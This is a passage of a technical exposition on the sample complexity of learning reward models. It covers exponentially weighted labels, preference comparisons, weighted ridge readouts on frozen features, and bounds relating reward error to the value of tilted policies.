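The first two terms are equal in size at β₁ = 72, so the leading term describes the signal only when β₁ is well above this value. This threshold does not grow with the dimension, but it is still high in practice, at about fifteen times the reward's standard deviation of 4.9.

But the signal does not vanish when the expansion fails. Numerical integration for noiseless labels gives the exact coefficients below. The last column uses the rule that, near the start, the number of samples is proportional to the mean square of the multiplier t, divided by the squared coefficient.

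| β₁ | Leading term 192/β₁ | Exact degree-2 coefficient | Samples, relative to β₁ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 210 |
| 72 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 192 | 387 | 1.5 |

Weighting therefore works worst in the range where Lemma 4.2 gives an accurate formula. Squaring the labels by hand would need about 6 times as many samples as weighting at β₁ = 10, because the square gives enormous influence to the rare inputs with rewards of −100 or below, while the exponential weight nearly removes them.

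These figures make low temperatures look better than they are, because the labels are noiseless and the zero point of the reward happens to be convenient. Subtracting 6 from every reward makes the best possible reward 0. This changes neither the tilted policy nor the information about θ, but the degree-2 coefficient of y e^(y/β₁) now passes through zero near β₁ = 2.8 and is negative below that. This happens because the multiplier y e^(y/β₁) no longer always rises with the reward. For negative y, it is close to zero for both the best samples (where y is near 0) and the worst (where the weight e^(y/β₁) vanishes), and it is most negative at y = −β₁. The coefficient must cross zero in this case because it is the derivative, with respect to 1/β₁, of the average of e^(y/β₁)(u² − 1). This average is zero at infinite temperature, positive at intermediate temperatures, and zero again in the limit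 of zero temperature.

At the crossing, the first layer gets no degree-2 signal. Below it, units with positive readout coefficients swap roles with units with negative ones, which does little harm when the initial signs are random. The zero point of a reward is often arbitrary, so a developer who uses these weights at a low temperature would do well to try more than one offset.

### Why earlier analyses needed a rising temperature

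The exponential transformation of labels comes from work on transformers. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that predicts the label of a new input from labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The attention layer's softmax takes exponentials, and the labels are part of the input, so each example's label y enters the output multiplied by e^(y/ρ), where ρ is the softmax temperature. Nishikawa and colleagues prove that a clipped version of this product has an information exponent equal to the generative exponent of the link.

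The attention output then behaves like a constant plus a multiple of (θ·x)^p, so the number of examples needed in the prompt depends on the generative exponent. The number of tasks needed for pretraining still grows with the information exponent, so the saving applies only when the trained model is used on a task with a new θ. In an experiment with a six-layer GPT-2 model and the link He₃, the number of examples needed to reach a fixed test error grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16. For this link, methods with fixed features need about d³ examples, and correlational methods need about d^1.5.

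Clipping is necessary for a general polynomial link because the exponential can have an infinite average. With the link u³, for example, e^(u³/ρ) grows faster than the Gaussian density falls. According to Higuchi and colleagues, the clipped analysis works only at temperatures that grow as a power of log d. They instead assume that the reward is bounded above, which makes clipping unnecessary and allows a fixed temperature. A fixed temperature matters because the weights become more uniform as the temperature rises. If the temperature had to grow like (log d)², the bound for I = 2 would contain an extra factor of (log d)⁴, about 2,300 at d = 1,000.

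It does not change the power of d, though, and recovery times of this kind are usually stated without powers of log d anyway. At d = 1,000, (log d)² is 48, less than the 72 of the running example. In dimensions of practical interest, the link's constants can therefore matter as much as the logarithm that Higuchi and colleagues removed.

A developer need not keep the weights for the whole first stage. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, extend the transformer setting by also updating some parameters at test time. They use the exponentially transformed labels only up to weak recovery, then switch to the raw ones. Once the overlap is no longer tiny, a high information exponent has little effect, and the number of samples for strong recovery no longer depends on the generative exponent. They also find that the remaining error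 shrinks geometrically near the end, so an overlap of 1 − ε takes about (1/ε) log(1/ε) samples instead of 1/ε². In the set-up of Higuchi and colleagues, a similar switch could remove the factor β₁^(2(I−1)) from the strong-recovery time if the activation has suitable signs at the higher degrees.

### What a comparison tells the first layer

A preference label has only two values, so raising it to a power or weighting it by an exponential achieves nothing. However, the annotator's choice already applies a useful nonlinear function to the rewards before anyone records a label. If comparisons instead behaved like coarse versions of the raw scores, they would be a poor signal for the running example. The following derivation, including its numbers for the running example, is an elementary calculation and does not come from a published paper.

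Take two independent inputs x₁ and x₂ from the reference distribution. Let z be 1 if the annotator prefers x₁ and −1 otherwise. When the network's output is near zero, the Bradley-Terry loss has slope −z/2 with respect to the reward difference r(x₁) − r(x₂), and gradient descent moves the weights along

½ z (∇r(x₁) − ∇r(x₂)).

If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards r*(x) = g(θ·x), the average of z for a given pair is

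2σ(r*(x₁) − r*(x₂)) − 1 = tanh((r*(x₁) − r*(x₂))/2).

Exchanging x₁ and x₂ changes the sign of both factors, so the two halves of the update have the same average. The average update is therefore

average of h(r*(x)) ∇r(x), with h(v) = average over x′ of tanh((v − r*(x′))/2).

On average, the first layer receives the same gradient as it would from numerical scores h(r*(x)). If an input with reward v wins a share q of its comparisons with random opponents, its score is h(v) = 2q − 1. The function h increases with v and stays between −1 and 1.

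For an increasing link, h(g(u)) is increasing too, and any increasing function of u has a positive degree-1 coefficient. Comparisons then have information exponent 1, just like raw scores. The running example is more interesting. Multiply its rewards by a small factor s, which makes the annotator's choices noisier, and expand the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(v) = v − v³/3 + …. The linear term reproduces the raw scores and has no degree-2 component. The cubic term contains the cube of the reward, and it gives a degree-2 coefficient of

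(s³/24) × 27,648 = 1,152 s³.

Plain comparisons thus reduce the information exponent from 4 to 2, because they give a nonzero second-order Hermite coefficient where raw scores give zero. By the drift argument of the previous section, online SGD on comparisons should leave the starting region after about d log d pairs, compared with d³ numerical scores.

Comparisons help for the same reason as the Huber loss. For most inputs, a larger u² is better, but in the raw scores, rare inputs with very low rewards cancel this trend. A comparison can record only that such an input lost, not by how much, so the trend becomes visible.

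The cubic formula holds only for very small s. The next term is about −12 million s⁵, which matches the cubic term in size near s = 0.01, where the annotator chooses almost at random. For the unscaled rewards (s = 1), numerical integration gives a degree-2 coefficient of 0.35. For an annotator who never errs, the coefficient is exactly (2/π)(1 − 8e^(−3)), or about 0.38.

Each pair contains two inputs, which halves the variance of the update. With this reduction, the running example at s = 1 needs about 2.5 times as many pairs as it would need noiseless scores with reward weights at β₁ = 10. This increase is small, given that a preference label has only two values.

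Training requires many more pairs when annotators are noisy. For small s, the coefficient is proportional to s³ and the required number of pairs to 1/s⁶, so halving all reward differences multiplies the number of pairs by 64. If the link has a linear trend, the factor is only 4. Pukdee and colleagues likewise find that the speed of preference learning depends on how clear the preferences are.

The link He₃ behaves similarly. Its raw information exponent is 3, but with comparisons its degree-1 coefficient is about −13.5s³ for small s. Both examples reach the generative exponent, but h is a single function fixed by the annotator and the opponents, so its coefficient at that degree could be zero for some other link.

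This calculation covers only the average gradient at the start of training, so it does not prove recovery. A recovery theorem would also have to control the random part of the updates, track the overlap once higher degrees matter, and handle a network output that moves away from zero. Theorem 4.3 does none of this for comparisons because it assumes numerical labels throughout. The calculation does show that the lack of numerical scores does not by itself prevent feature learning, even for a link where plain regression on the scores fails.

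### Two responses to the same prompt

The two inputs in a preference pair are dependent because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose that some coordinates of x describe the prompt and the rest describe the response, and that θ is split the same way. The projections θ·x₁ and θ·x₂ then share the prompt's contribution. Let ρ be the fraction of the projection's variance that comes from the prompt, which is also the correlation between the two projections.

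The symmetry argument still works, but an input's score h now depends on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. The score is therefore a function of both θ·x and the prompt's own projection. With a linear link, the prompt's contribution cancels. The first layer then learns the response part of θ but gets no information about the prompt part, which isn't needed to choose between responses.

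With a nonlinear link the prompt can change which response is better, so some information about its part of θ survives. For the running example with small s, the degree-2 coefficient along θ becomes

s³ (1,152 − 864ρ² − 1,728ρ⁴ + 1,440ρ⁶).

The coefficient equals 1,152s³ when the prompt plays no role and zero when it determines everything. At ρ = 0.5 the coefficient is about 850s³, a quarter lower, and at ρ = 0.9 it is only 84s³. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient, so ρ = 0.9 requires nearly 200 times as many pairs as independent inputs would. This is partly because the two responses then have similar rewards, which makes the choices between them noisier.

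The choice of competing responses also matters, because the score h depends on the distribution they come from. If they are so bad that they lose to almost everything, h is nearly constant over the good responses. Zhao notes that in practice, when every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

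### Pairs that look alike

The calculations so far give all pairs the same influence, apart from the annotator's choice. This is reasonable for independent Gaussian inputs, since any two are about √(2d) apart in high dimension. The distance between two language model responses varies far more. Two programs may differ in one character, while a refusal and a full answer have almost nothing in common.

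Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, work out how this affects training on the Bradley-Terry loss. Let φ₊ and φ₋ be the last internal vectors of the network for the chosen and the rejected response. For the scalar head, the length of the gradient on one pair is exactly

(1 − σ(r(x₊) − r(x₋))) · ‖φ₊ − φ₋‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two representations. An upper bound of the same form applies to the body of the network, where the features are learned, if a change in the weights has similar effects on responses with similar representations. A pair that the model ranks wrongly may therefore produce only a small update if the representations of its two responses are nearly the same.

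Measurements by Xie and colleagues agree with the formula. When they grouped pairs by prediction error, the gradient within each group still grew with the distance. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, the reasoning category had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Its pairs often differ by a single logical mistake, and these are the pairs for which a reward model most needs a new feature.

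Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average of the distances divided by that pair's own distance. They tested it on two language models of two to three billion parameters, each trained on two data sets of 80,000 pairs. It consistently improved the reward models, with gains of more than 5% in the reasoning category.

These weights differ in kind from those of Higuchi and colleagues. NormBT's weight depends on the two responses but not on which one won. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the network can represent the true reward, this weighting doesn't change the best possible reward function, because the true probabilities minimise the expected loss on every pair. It only changes how fast the model learns from each kind of pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, the weighting also changes the solution, because training then fits the best compromise across pairs,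 and NormBT gives more weight to pairs whose responses look similar.

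## Second stage: fitting the output layer on frozen features

When the first stage succeeds, many of the units point almost exactly along θ, but the network's output is not yet a useful reward because the readout still has its random signs from the start of training. The second stage must find the curve g, a function of one variable, and build it from the outputs of the aligned units. Higuchi and colleagues do this with a weighted ridge regression on numerical labels.

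### The weighted ridge fit

The developer freezes all the directions wⱼ, draws a bias bⱼ for each unit uniformly from an interval around zero, and collects T₂ new samples (xᵢ, yᵢ). The width of the interval grows as a power of log d. The readout a then minimises

(1/T₂) Σᵢ Wᵢ (yᵢ − a·φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖a‖²,

where φ(x) is the vector of features divided by N, Wᵢ is a positive weight and λ is the ridge penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution directly:

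a = (A + λI)⁻¹ c, with A = (1/T₂) Σᵢ Wᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ and c = (1/T₂) Σᵢ Wᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ).

The weights concentrate the fit on inputs that the eventual policy will favour. They depend on the deployment temperature β₂, which is used to define the policy from the fitted reward and is typically lower than the feature-learning temperature β₁. Higuchi and colleagues analyse two choices, Wᵢ = e^(yᵢ/β₂), which uses the observed label yᵢ, and Wᵢ = e^(r₀(xᵢ)/β₂), which uses a frozen proxy reward r₀.

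The fit also discards every input whose projection onto S is longer than a radius R, where S is the space spanned by θ and all the frozen directions. R must be at least of order √(dim S). Without this cut, the learned reward could grow so fast far from the origin that the tilted policy would not exist. This can happen because the activation is a polynomial that is bounded above, and multiplying it by a negative readout coefficient makes it unbounded above. Since S includes the unknown θ, no developer could apply the cut exactly, so it is best read as a device of the proof.

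### Why the units need biases

Without biases, all perfectly aligned units compute the same function, s(θ·x), and the output layer can only rescale it. For example, the activation s(t) = −t⁴ meets the paper's conditions, but the best multiple of −u⁴ explains only 23% of the variance of the running example, g(u) = 6u² − u⁴ − 3, however many aligned units there are.

With biases, the same direction yields many different functions of u. Five of them are enough here:

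g(u) = 3s(u) − (7/6)[s(u+1) + s(u−1)] + (1/6)[s(u+2) + s(u−2)].

Any five distinct biases are enough, because five different shifts of a fourth-degree polynomial can be combined into any polynomial of degree four or less. The developer doesn't know g and so can't choose the biases to suit it, but random biases work for every polynomial link of degree four or less. For links that are not polynomials, Lee and colleagues add a ReLU component to the activation, because polynomial features of a fixed degree can't approximate such links to arbitrary accuracy.

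Although five units suffice, the theory asks for a wide network because spreading the readout over more units keeps the coefficients small. The network divides each coefficient by N, so with N = 1,000 a readout that uses only five units needs coefficients of 3,000, about −1,167 and about 167, and ‖a‖² is about 12 million. If 200 units share each of the five biases, the largest coefficient is 15 and ‖a‖² is about 59,000, which makes the penalty term 200 times smaller. Lee and colleagues base their proof on such a readout, which they call a certificate. The proof only requires that some readout with both a small error and small coefficients exists, since the ridge solution cannot have a larger penalised loss than this one. Higuchi and colleagues use the same construction and get a certificate with ‖a‖² of order N.

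### Why the samples must be fresh

Ba and colleagues explain that refitting on the old data would make the analysis much harder, because the trained directions depend on those data. The dependence can also do real damage. Suppose the first stage is one giant step, after which the aligned part of each direction is proportional to

v = (1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ.

On a training input xᵢ, the projection v·xᵢ contains the term yᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n, which is close to yᵢ·d/n, so the feature contains a copy of the label it is supposed to predict. In the running example v is pure noise, so v·x is uncorrelated with the label on new inputs. But on the training inputs the correlation is √(d/(n+d)), which is 0.71 when n = d and still 0.30 when n = 10d. A readout fitted on the same data would therefore give this useless feature a large coefficient.

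With fresh samples, the frozen features are fixed functions and the new label noise is independent of them. The product of any feature and the noise therefore has mean zero, and the matrix A differs from its expectation only by ordinary sampling error. Ba and colleagues compare this to pretraining the representation on separate data. For a reward model, it would mean holding some labelled data out of the first stage. These proofs assume independence, so a developer who reuses data loses the guarantee but may still get a good readout, particularly when n is much larger than d.

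### The prediction error and its two parts

Higuchi and colleagues measure the error of the fitted reward r̂ under the tilted distribution at temperature β₂, restricted to the ball of radius R, and they ignore constant shifts. For label weights and a reward with an ordinary quadratic peak, such as the running example, their bound is

mean squared error ≲ β₂^(−3/2) (1/N² + ε²) + β₂^(−3/4) / √(T₂δ),

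with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The symbol ≲ hides constant factors. Flatter peaks give milder powers of β₂, for example −5/4 and −5/8 when the reward falls off like the fourth power of the distance from its maximum.

The first part, the approximation error, is the error that the best readout with moderate coefficients would still make on these features. It depends on the width N and on how far the recovered overlaps fall short of 1. More samples do not reduce it. The second part is the sampling error from having only T₂ samples.

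The proof compares the ridge solution with the certificate on the T₂ samples and then moves from the samples to the whole distribution. This second step is where the penalty is needed. Sampling error in A could make a readout with huge coefficients look accurate on the sample when it is not, and the possible discrepancy grows in proportion to ‖a‖². The penalty covers it if

λ ≥ C √(M₄/(T₂δ)), where M₄ is the average of W²‖φ(x)‖⁴.

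An unnecessarily large λ also reduces accuracy, because the certificate includes a penalty of order λN. Higuchi and colleagues therefore set λ at the scale of the lower limit. Their formula contains the factor e^((B+τ)/β₂), where B is the maximum reward and τ the noise radius. In the running example with τ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.1, this factor is about 10²⁸, but its size only reflects the scale of the weights. Once all weights are divided by their average, λ is proportional to β₂^(−3/4)/√(T₂δ), so it should rise when the temperature falls and halve when the number of samples quadruples.

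The sampling part falls slowly, so halving the mean squared error takes four times as many samples, and halving its square root takes sixteen times as many. In ordinary regression with a fixed, small number of coefficients, the squared error falls faster, like 1/T₂. The dependence on δ is also poor because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which requires only an average but gives weak control of rare events. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the product T₂δ is only 100. The slow rate and the poor dependence on δ probably come from the proof more than from the procedure.

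The constant in front of the sampling term depends on N, and the constants in both parts depend on R and on the frozen directions, so 1/N is not the rate at which wider networks improve. R must grow like √(dim S), and units that failed to align add dimensions to S, so a wider network needs a larger ball. With N and d both about 1,000, R is at least about 32, and a fourth-degree feature can reach a million inside the ball. Lee and colleagues state the dependence on width explicitly in their unweighted version. For a squared error of order ε², they require about N⁴/ε⁴ samples in the second stage, with N of order 1/ε, which comes to 1/ε⁸ apart from constants and powers of log d. At ε = 0.1 this is 10⁸, compared with d/ε² = 10⁵ for strong recovery at d = 1,000. The second-stage count contains no power of d, so the first stage needs more samples in very high dimension. At moderate dimension, the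 proven bound is larger for the second stage, which is supposed to be the easy one, although I expect that far fewer samples are enough in practice, as with most bounds of this type.

### How errors in the directions carry over

A unit with overlap 1 − ε measures u = θ·x with some error. Its input is (1 − ε)u plus a Gaussian term from directions perpendicular to θ. This term is unrelated to the reward and has a standard deviation of about √(2ε), or 0.14 at ε = 0.01.

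Whether the readout can remove the blur depends on how the units' errors are related. If each recovered unit has its own independent sideways part, averaging over many units cancels most of it. The remaining squared error is of order ε/N, which is never more than 1/N² + ε², so the bound above holds. If all recovered units share one direction, the limit derived above for the running example applies, and even the best readout leaves about 8ε of the variance unexplained, or 7.7% at ε = 0.01. This error is proportional to ε rather than ε², and adding units or second-stage samples cannot reduce it.

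Shared errors seem more realistic for this algorithm. All units have the same activation and train on the same samples, so once they are close to θ they receive almost the same updates. If their errors are shared, a squared error of q requires ε of order q, and the first stage needs about d/q² samples instead of the d/q that the bound suggests. Lee and colleagues state an overall guarantee of squared error q with about d/q² first-stage samples, which is consistent with this slower rate.

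Accurate directions matter more at low deployment temperatures. At temperature β₂, the tilted policy in the running example keeps u within narrow bands around ±1.73, each with a standard deviation of about √(β₂/24), or 0.065 at β₂ = 0.1. A blur of 0.14 is about twice that. The blur is narrower than the band only if ε is below about β₂/48, which is 0.002 at this temperature. Strong recovery takes time proportional to 1/ε², so a developer who plans to deploy at a low temperature has to train the directions for longer.

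### Label weights and the constant shift

Since the weights e^(y/β₂) favour samples with positive noise, the weighted average of the noise is no longer zero, and the regression aims at the true reward plus

τ coth(τ/β₂) − β₂.

For τ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.1, the fitted reward is too high by 0.40. The noise has the same distribution for every input, so this shift is the same everywhere, and the normalising constant of the tilted policy removes it.

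The argument fails if some inputs have noisier labels than others. Suppose annotators' scores have a noise radius of 0.5 for one kind of response and 1 for another, so the shifts are 0.40 and 0.90. At β₂ = 0.1, the difference of 0.5 multiplies the probability of the noisier kind by e⁵, or about 150, even if the true rewards are equal. Scores for long or contentious answers may well be noisier than scores for short factual ones, so it is worth checking the assumption of identical noise before using label weights.

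### How many samples the weights leave

Label weights also waste data. The effective sample size, introduced above for the noise alone, also depends on how much the true rewards vary. Since the noise is independent of the input, the effective share of the samples is a product of two factors:

[Z(β₂)² / Z(β₂/2)] · [(β₂/τ) tanh(τ/β₂)],

where Z(β) is the average of e^(g(u)/β) under the reference distribution. The first factor comes from the differences in true reward, the second from the noise. Numerical integration for the running example with τ = 0.5 gives the following values.

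| β₂ | Share left by the reward factor | Share left by the noise factor | Effective samples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 92% | 1,460 |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 20% | 83 |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 2% | 3 |

When β₂ = 0.1, the 10,000 labelled samples are equivalent to about 83 equally weighted ones. The loss from the reward factor is partly deliberate, because most reference samples lie far from the peaks and the policy will rarely produce anything like them. The loss from the noise factor has no benefit. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.29, compared with 4.9 for the reward, but its effect depends on its size relative to the temperature. At low temperatures the effective number of samples scales as β₂^(3/2), so reducing β₂ tenfold reduces it by a factor of about 32.

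The same calculation explains why the approximation error in the bound grows as β₂ falls. The certificate's error is small on average over unweighted samples, but the proof covers the case where all of this error falls where the weight is largest. At β₂ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is about 340 times the average.

### Weights from a proxy reward

Proxy weights avoid both problems with noise. The weight e^(r₀(x)/β₂) depends only on the input, so positive and negative noise get equal weight, the regression estimates the true reward without a shift, and the noise factor disappears. If the proxy were perfect, 10,000 samples at β₂ = 0.1 would be equivalent to about 415 equally weighted samples.

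The proxy that Higuchi and colleagues analyse is far from perfect. It combines the frozen features with the initial random-sign readout, which has not been fitted to the labels. For an even link, only units with one of the two signs move towards θ, so the signs of the recovered units are not entirely random. But the sum of these units is an average of shifted activations. Its shape comes from the activation rather than from g, so it may favour inputs that the true reward ranks low. The first stage also needs small initial coefficients. If they are small compared with β₂, the proxy weights are almost equal for typical inputs, and the fit is close to an unweighted regression.

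The bound for proxy weights has the same two parts, with the powers of β₂ replaced by powers of

C₀ = largest proxy weight / average proxy weight.

The approximation part is C₀(1/N² + ε²) and the sampling part is √(C₀/(T₂δ)). Both grow with C₀, which depends heavily on the quality of the proxy. Because the proxy also responds to the directions of failed units, C₀ can in the worst case grow like β₂^(−dim S), or like β₂^(−dim S/2) if the proxy has an ordinary quadratic peak inside the ball. With dim S = 100 and β₂ = 0.1, even the second rate gives 10⁵⁰, which makes the guarantee vacuous. A perfect proxy for the running example would have C₀ ≈ 34, a tenth of the corresponding ratio for label weights.

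Higuchi and colleagues also outline a sequential version. The developer splits the T₂ samples into K blocks, fits a readout to the labels in the first block, uses the resulting reward to weight the second block, and repeats this for the remaining blocks. Holding the proxy fixed within each block keeps the problem convex, whereas updating the weights and the readout together would make it highly non-convex. They state that their argument applies to each block in turn but write out only the case K = 1.

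Using only one block for each fit makes the sampling part of the squared error √K times larger, which doubles it for K = 4. Overestimates in the proxy are easier to correct than underestimates. If the proxy from one block is too high in a region, the next block gives that region high weight, and its new labels can correct the error. A region where the proxy is too low gets almost no weight in the next block, so the error can persist.

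### Fitting the readout to comparisons

With preference pairs, the developer would replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry loss and keep the penalty λ‖a‖². This is logistic regression on the feature differences φ(x₊) − φ(x₋), which is a convex problem. The penalty makes the solution unique, but the solution has no closed form, so the developer has to use an iterative method. Biases are still necessary for the same reason as before. Fresh pairs are still useful because directions trained on the old choices depend on the random errors in those choices.

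A comparison usually gives less information about the rewards than two numerical scores. Near a reward difference of Δ, the curvature of the loss is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and one comparison measures the difference with a variance of roughly the inverse of this curvature. For two equally good responses, the variance is 4. Two scores with noise radius 0.5 measure the same difference with a variance of 0.17, so it takes about 24 comparisons to match the precision of one pair of scores. At a difference of 6, the variance of a comparison is about 405, because the better response almost always wins and the result gives little information about the margin.

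Weighting needs more care as well. Label weights are impossible without a score y, and the obvious substitute, giving each pair the weight e^(r₀(x₊)/β₂) according to its winner, changes the answer. For a given pair, the weighted loss is smallest when the fitted difference equals

r*(x₁) − r*(x₂) + (r₀(x₁) − r₀(x₂))/β₂,

where r* is the true reward. The regression therefore aims at r* + r₀/β₂. Unlike the constant shift in the numerical case, this affects the policy. With a perfect proxy and β₂ = 0.1, the fitted reward would be eleven times the true one. A weight that treats the two responses symmetrically, such as e^((r₀(x₁)+r₀(x₂))/β₂), cancels from the calculation and leaves the target unchanged.

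No one has yet proved a counterpart of the ridge bound for this procedure. The proof for numerical labels splits each label into the target and a noise term with weighted average zero, and the squared loss then separates cleanly. The logistic loss does not separate this way, and its curvature is tiny for lopsided pairs, so the error in the reward can be large even when the excess loss is small. The frozen features also represent the true reward only approximately, whereas Higuchi and colleagues point out that existing analyses with fixed features typically assume a reward that is linear in known features. A proof would have to bound the effect of this mismatch under the tilted distribution, using directions learned from comparisons.

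## From reward error to policy value

The previous section bounds the error of the fitted reward r̂, but the developer wants to know the expected true reward r* of the policy built from r̂. A small average error is not enough to determine this, because tilting moves probability to inputs with a high learned reward, whether or not their true reward is also high.

### Where an error does harm

In the running example, at a deployment temperature of β₂ = 0.1, a policy built from the true reward earns about 5.95 on average. Suppose r̂ equals r* except on a bad set of inputs with a reference probability of one in a million, where r* is 0 and r̂ is 8. The mean squared error under the reference distribution is 0.000064, which is tiny next to the reward's variance of 24. But before normalisation, tilting multiplies the probability of the bad set by e⁸⁰, and that of the inputs with the highest true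 reward by only e⁶⁰. The policy built from r̂ therefore puts more than 99.9% of its probability on the bad set, and its mean true reward is close to zero. At a temperature of 1, the same r̂ does almost no harm, because the bad set gets less than a ten-thousandth of the probability.

Large errors can also be harmless. Replace every true reward below −3 by −3. The mean squared error is now 13.6, more than half of the variance, yet the policy at β₂ = 0.1 is practically the same as before, because it almost never produces these inputs. (The figures for the running example in this section are elementary calculations and do not come from the papers.)

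*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports the same pattern for known rewards distorted in different regions. When the high-reward region is distorted, the policy looks acceptable near the reference policy, but its win rate collapses as it moves away. The win rate comes close to the optimum at a moderate distance from the reference policy when the distorted reward still ranks the top 10% of responses correctly, even if it scores all the others wrongly.

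### The three parts of the value gap

Higuchi and colleagues measure success by the value gap, the mean true reward of a target policy minus that of the policy built from r̂. The target is the tilted policy for r* at some temperature β*. They do not compare with the single best response because in open-ended generation, they argue, that is rarely what people want. Two intermediate policies split the gap into three parts. Both tilt with the true reward at β₂, but one of them is restricted to the ball of radius R from the previous section. This gives

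value gap = temperature mismatch + truncation + learning error.

The temperature mismatch is the mean true reward of the target policy minus that of the unrestricted intermediate policy. The derivative of the mean true reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of r* under the tilted policy. At low temperatures this variance is about β²/(2p), if the reward falls off like the 2p-th power of the distance from its flattest maximum. Integrating gives a mismatch of about (β₂ − β*)/(2p). In the running example p is 1, and the mean true reward is about 6 − β/2. When β₂ is below β*, the mismatch is negative because the intermediate policy has a higher mean true reward than the target. The theorems bound the absolute value of the mismatch, so this surplus counts as error, which makes sense only if the developer values the variety of the target policy.

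The two intermediate policies differ by truncation to the ball. If a share q of the unrestricted policy's probability lies outside the ball, truncation changes the mean true reward by at most √(q · variance)/(1 − q), where the variance is that of the true reward. At β₂ = 0.1 the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.07, so even q = 10% changes the mean by at most 0.025.

The learning error compares the restricted policy for r* with the restricted policy for r̂. It is the only part that depends on the training data.

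### Interpolating between the two rewards

To bound the learning error, Higuchi and colleagues move gradually from the true reward to the learned one. For t between 0 and 1, let

r_t = r* + t(r̂ − r*),

and let π_t be the tilted policy for r_t at temperature β₂, restricted to the ball. Differentiating the mean of r* under π_t gives a covariance:

d/dt (mean of r* under π_t) = (1/β₂) · Cov_t(r*, r̂ − r*).

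The factor 1/β₂ comes from the exponent r_t/β₂. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 and changing the sign gives the learning error exactly. A constant added to r̂ drops out because its covariance with any variable is zero. Errors that rise with the true reward increase the policy's value, since they act like a lower temperature. Errors that favour the worse inputs, as on the bad set, reduce it.

The next step replaces the covariance by something that the ridge bounds control. Let ν be the distribution that the second stage imitates with its sample weights, which is the tilted distribution of r* for label weights and that of the frozen proxy r₀ for proxy weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

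|learning error| ≤ (2 M_R D/β₂) · min over c of √(mean under ν of (r̂ − r* − c)²),

where M_R is the largest absolute value of r* in the ball and

D = ∫₀¹ √(mean under ν of (π_t/ν)²) dt.

D is the coverage factor. It equals 1 if every π_t coincides with ν. If π_t is ν confined to a region of ν-probability q, the integrand is 1/√q. D can become very large, as it does for the bad set. With label weights at β₂ = 0.1, the bad set has ν-probability of about 3 × 10⁻³¹, so no second-stage data would fall in it, and D exceeds 10¹⁴. The root mean squared error under ν is correspondingly tiny, but the product of all the factors is still above 100. The policy loses only about 6, so the inequality holds but is too loose to be useful.

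This argument does not depend on the kind of label, so it would also apply to a readout fitted to preference pairs. For policies that answer a given prompt, it applies to each prompt separately, with a separate constant c for each. Comparisons leave exactly these constants undetermined. Applying the argument to preference data still requires a bound on the error of such a readout under ν.

### The bounds for label weights and proxy weights

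Inserting the ridge bounds gives the main results. Write α = 1/(2p), N for the number of units, ε for the shortfall of the recovered overlaps from 1, and T₂ for the number of second-stage samples. The two parts that do not involve learning add up to at most

Γ = (α + a small correction) · |β* − β₂| + C_R β₂,

where C_R depends on the radius. For label weights, Theorem 5.3 states that with probability at least 1 − 4δ

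|value gap| ≲ Γ + M_R D [β₂^(−(α+3)/2) (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−(α+5)/4) (T₂δ)^(−1/4)].

Inside the bracket are the approximation error and the sampling error, both larger at lower temperatures. Theorem 5.4 covers proxy weights:

|value gap| ≲ Γ + M_R D [C₀^(1/2) β₂^(−1) (1/N + ε) + C₀^(1/4) β₂^(−1) (T₂δ)^(−1/4)].

C₀ is again the largest proxy weight divided by the average weight, and D now refers to the proxy's distribution. Corollary 5.5 uses the worst case from the previous section, where C₀ grows like β₂^(−dim S). The exponents of β₂ then become −1 − (dim S)/2 for the approximation error and −1 − (dim S)/4 for the sampling error.

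In the running example α is 1/2, so the label-weighted sampling term is proportional to β₂^(−11/8). Halving the temperature β₂ multiplies the term by 2^(11/8), or about 2.6. Because the term is inversely proportional to the fourth root of T₂, offsetting that increase takes 2^(11/2) times as many samples, or about 45 times as many. The table gives the same calculation for proxy weights, with the coverage factor held fixed and dim S = 20.

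| Weights in the second stage | Growth of the sampling term when β₂ halves | Samples needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect proxy | 2.2 | 23 times as many |
| Labels | 2.6 | 45 times as many |
| Proxy with an ordinary quadratic peak inside the ball | 11 | 16,000 times as many |
| Proxy, worst case | 64 | 2²⁴, about 17 million times as many |

For label weights, the approximation error grows by a factor of 3.4. Offsetting that requires about 3.4 times as many units. It also requires about 11 times as many first-stage samples, because strong recovery takes time proportional to 1/ε².

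In the running example, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the ideal policy's mean reward only from about 5.95 to 5.975. This example is a favourable case, because about a tenth of the reference inputs already have a reward above 5. Lowering the temperature raises the mean reward more when the best responses are rarer.

### Admissible deployment temperatures

Higuchi and colleagues turn this trade-off into a rule. The developer first chooses a tolerance η for the learning part of the bound. A temperature β is admissible if

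M_R · D̄(β) · L(β) ≤ η,

where L(β) is the bracket in the theorem and D̄(β) is an upper limit on the coverage factor. Among the admissible temperatures, the developer picks the one with the smallest Γ, and the value gap is then at most of order Γ + η. In effect, the developer deploys at the target temperature if it is admissible and otherwise at the admissible temperature with the best compromise. More units, more samples and more accurate directions can only enlarge the admissible set, provided that D̄ stays the same.

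The set of admissible temperatures grows slowly with the number of samples. If D̄ is constant and sampling error dominates, the lowest admissible temperature in the running example is proportional to T₂^(−2/11) for label weights, so ten times as many samples lower it by about a third. For proxy weights with dim S = 20, the same increase lowers it by 9% in the worst case.

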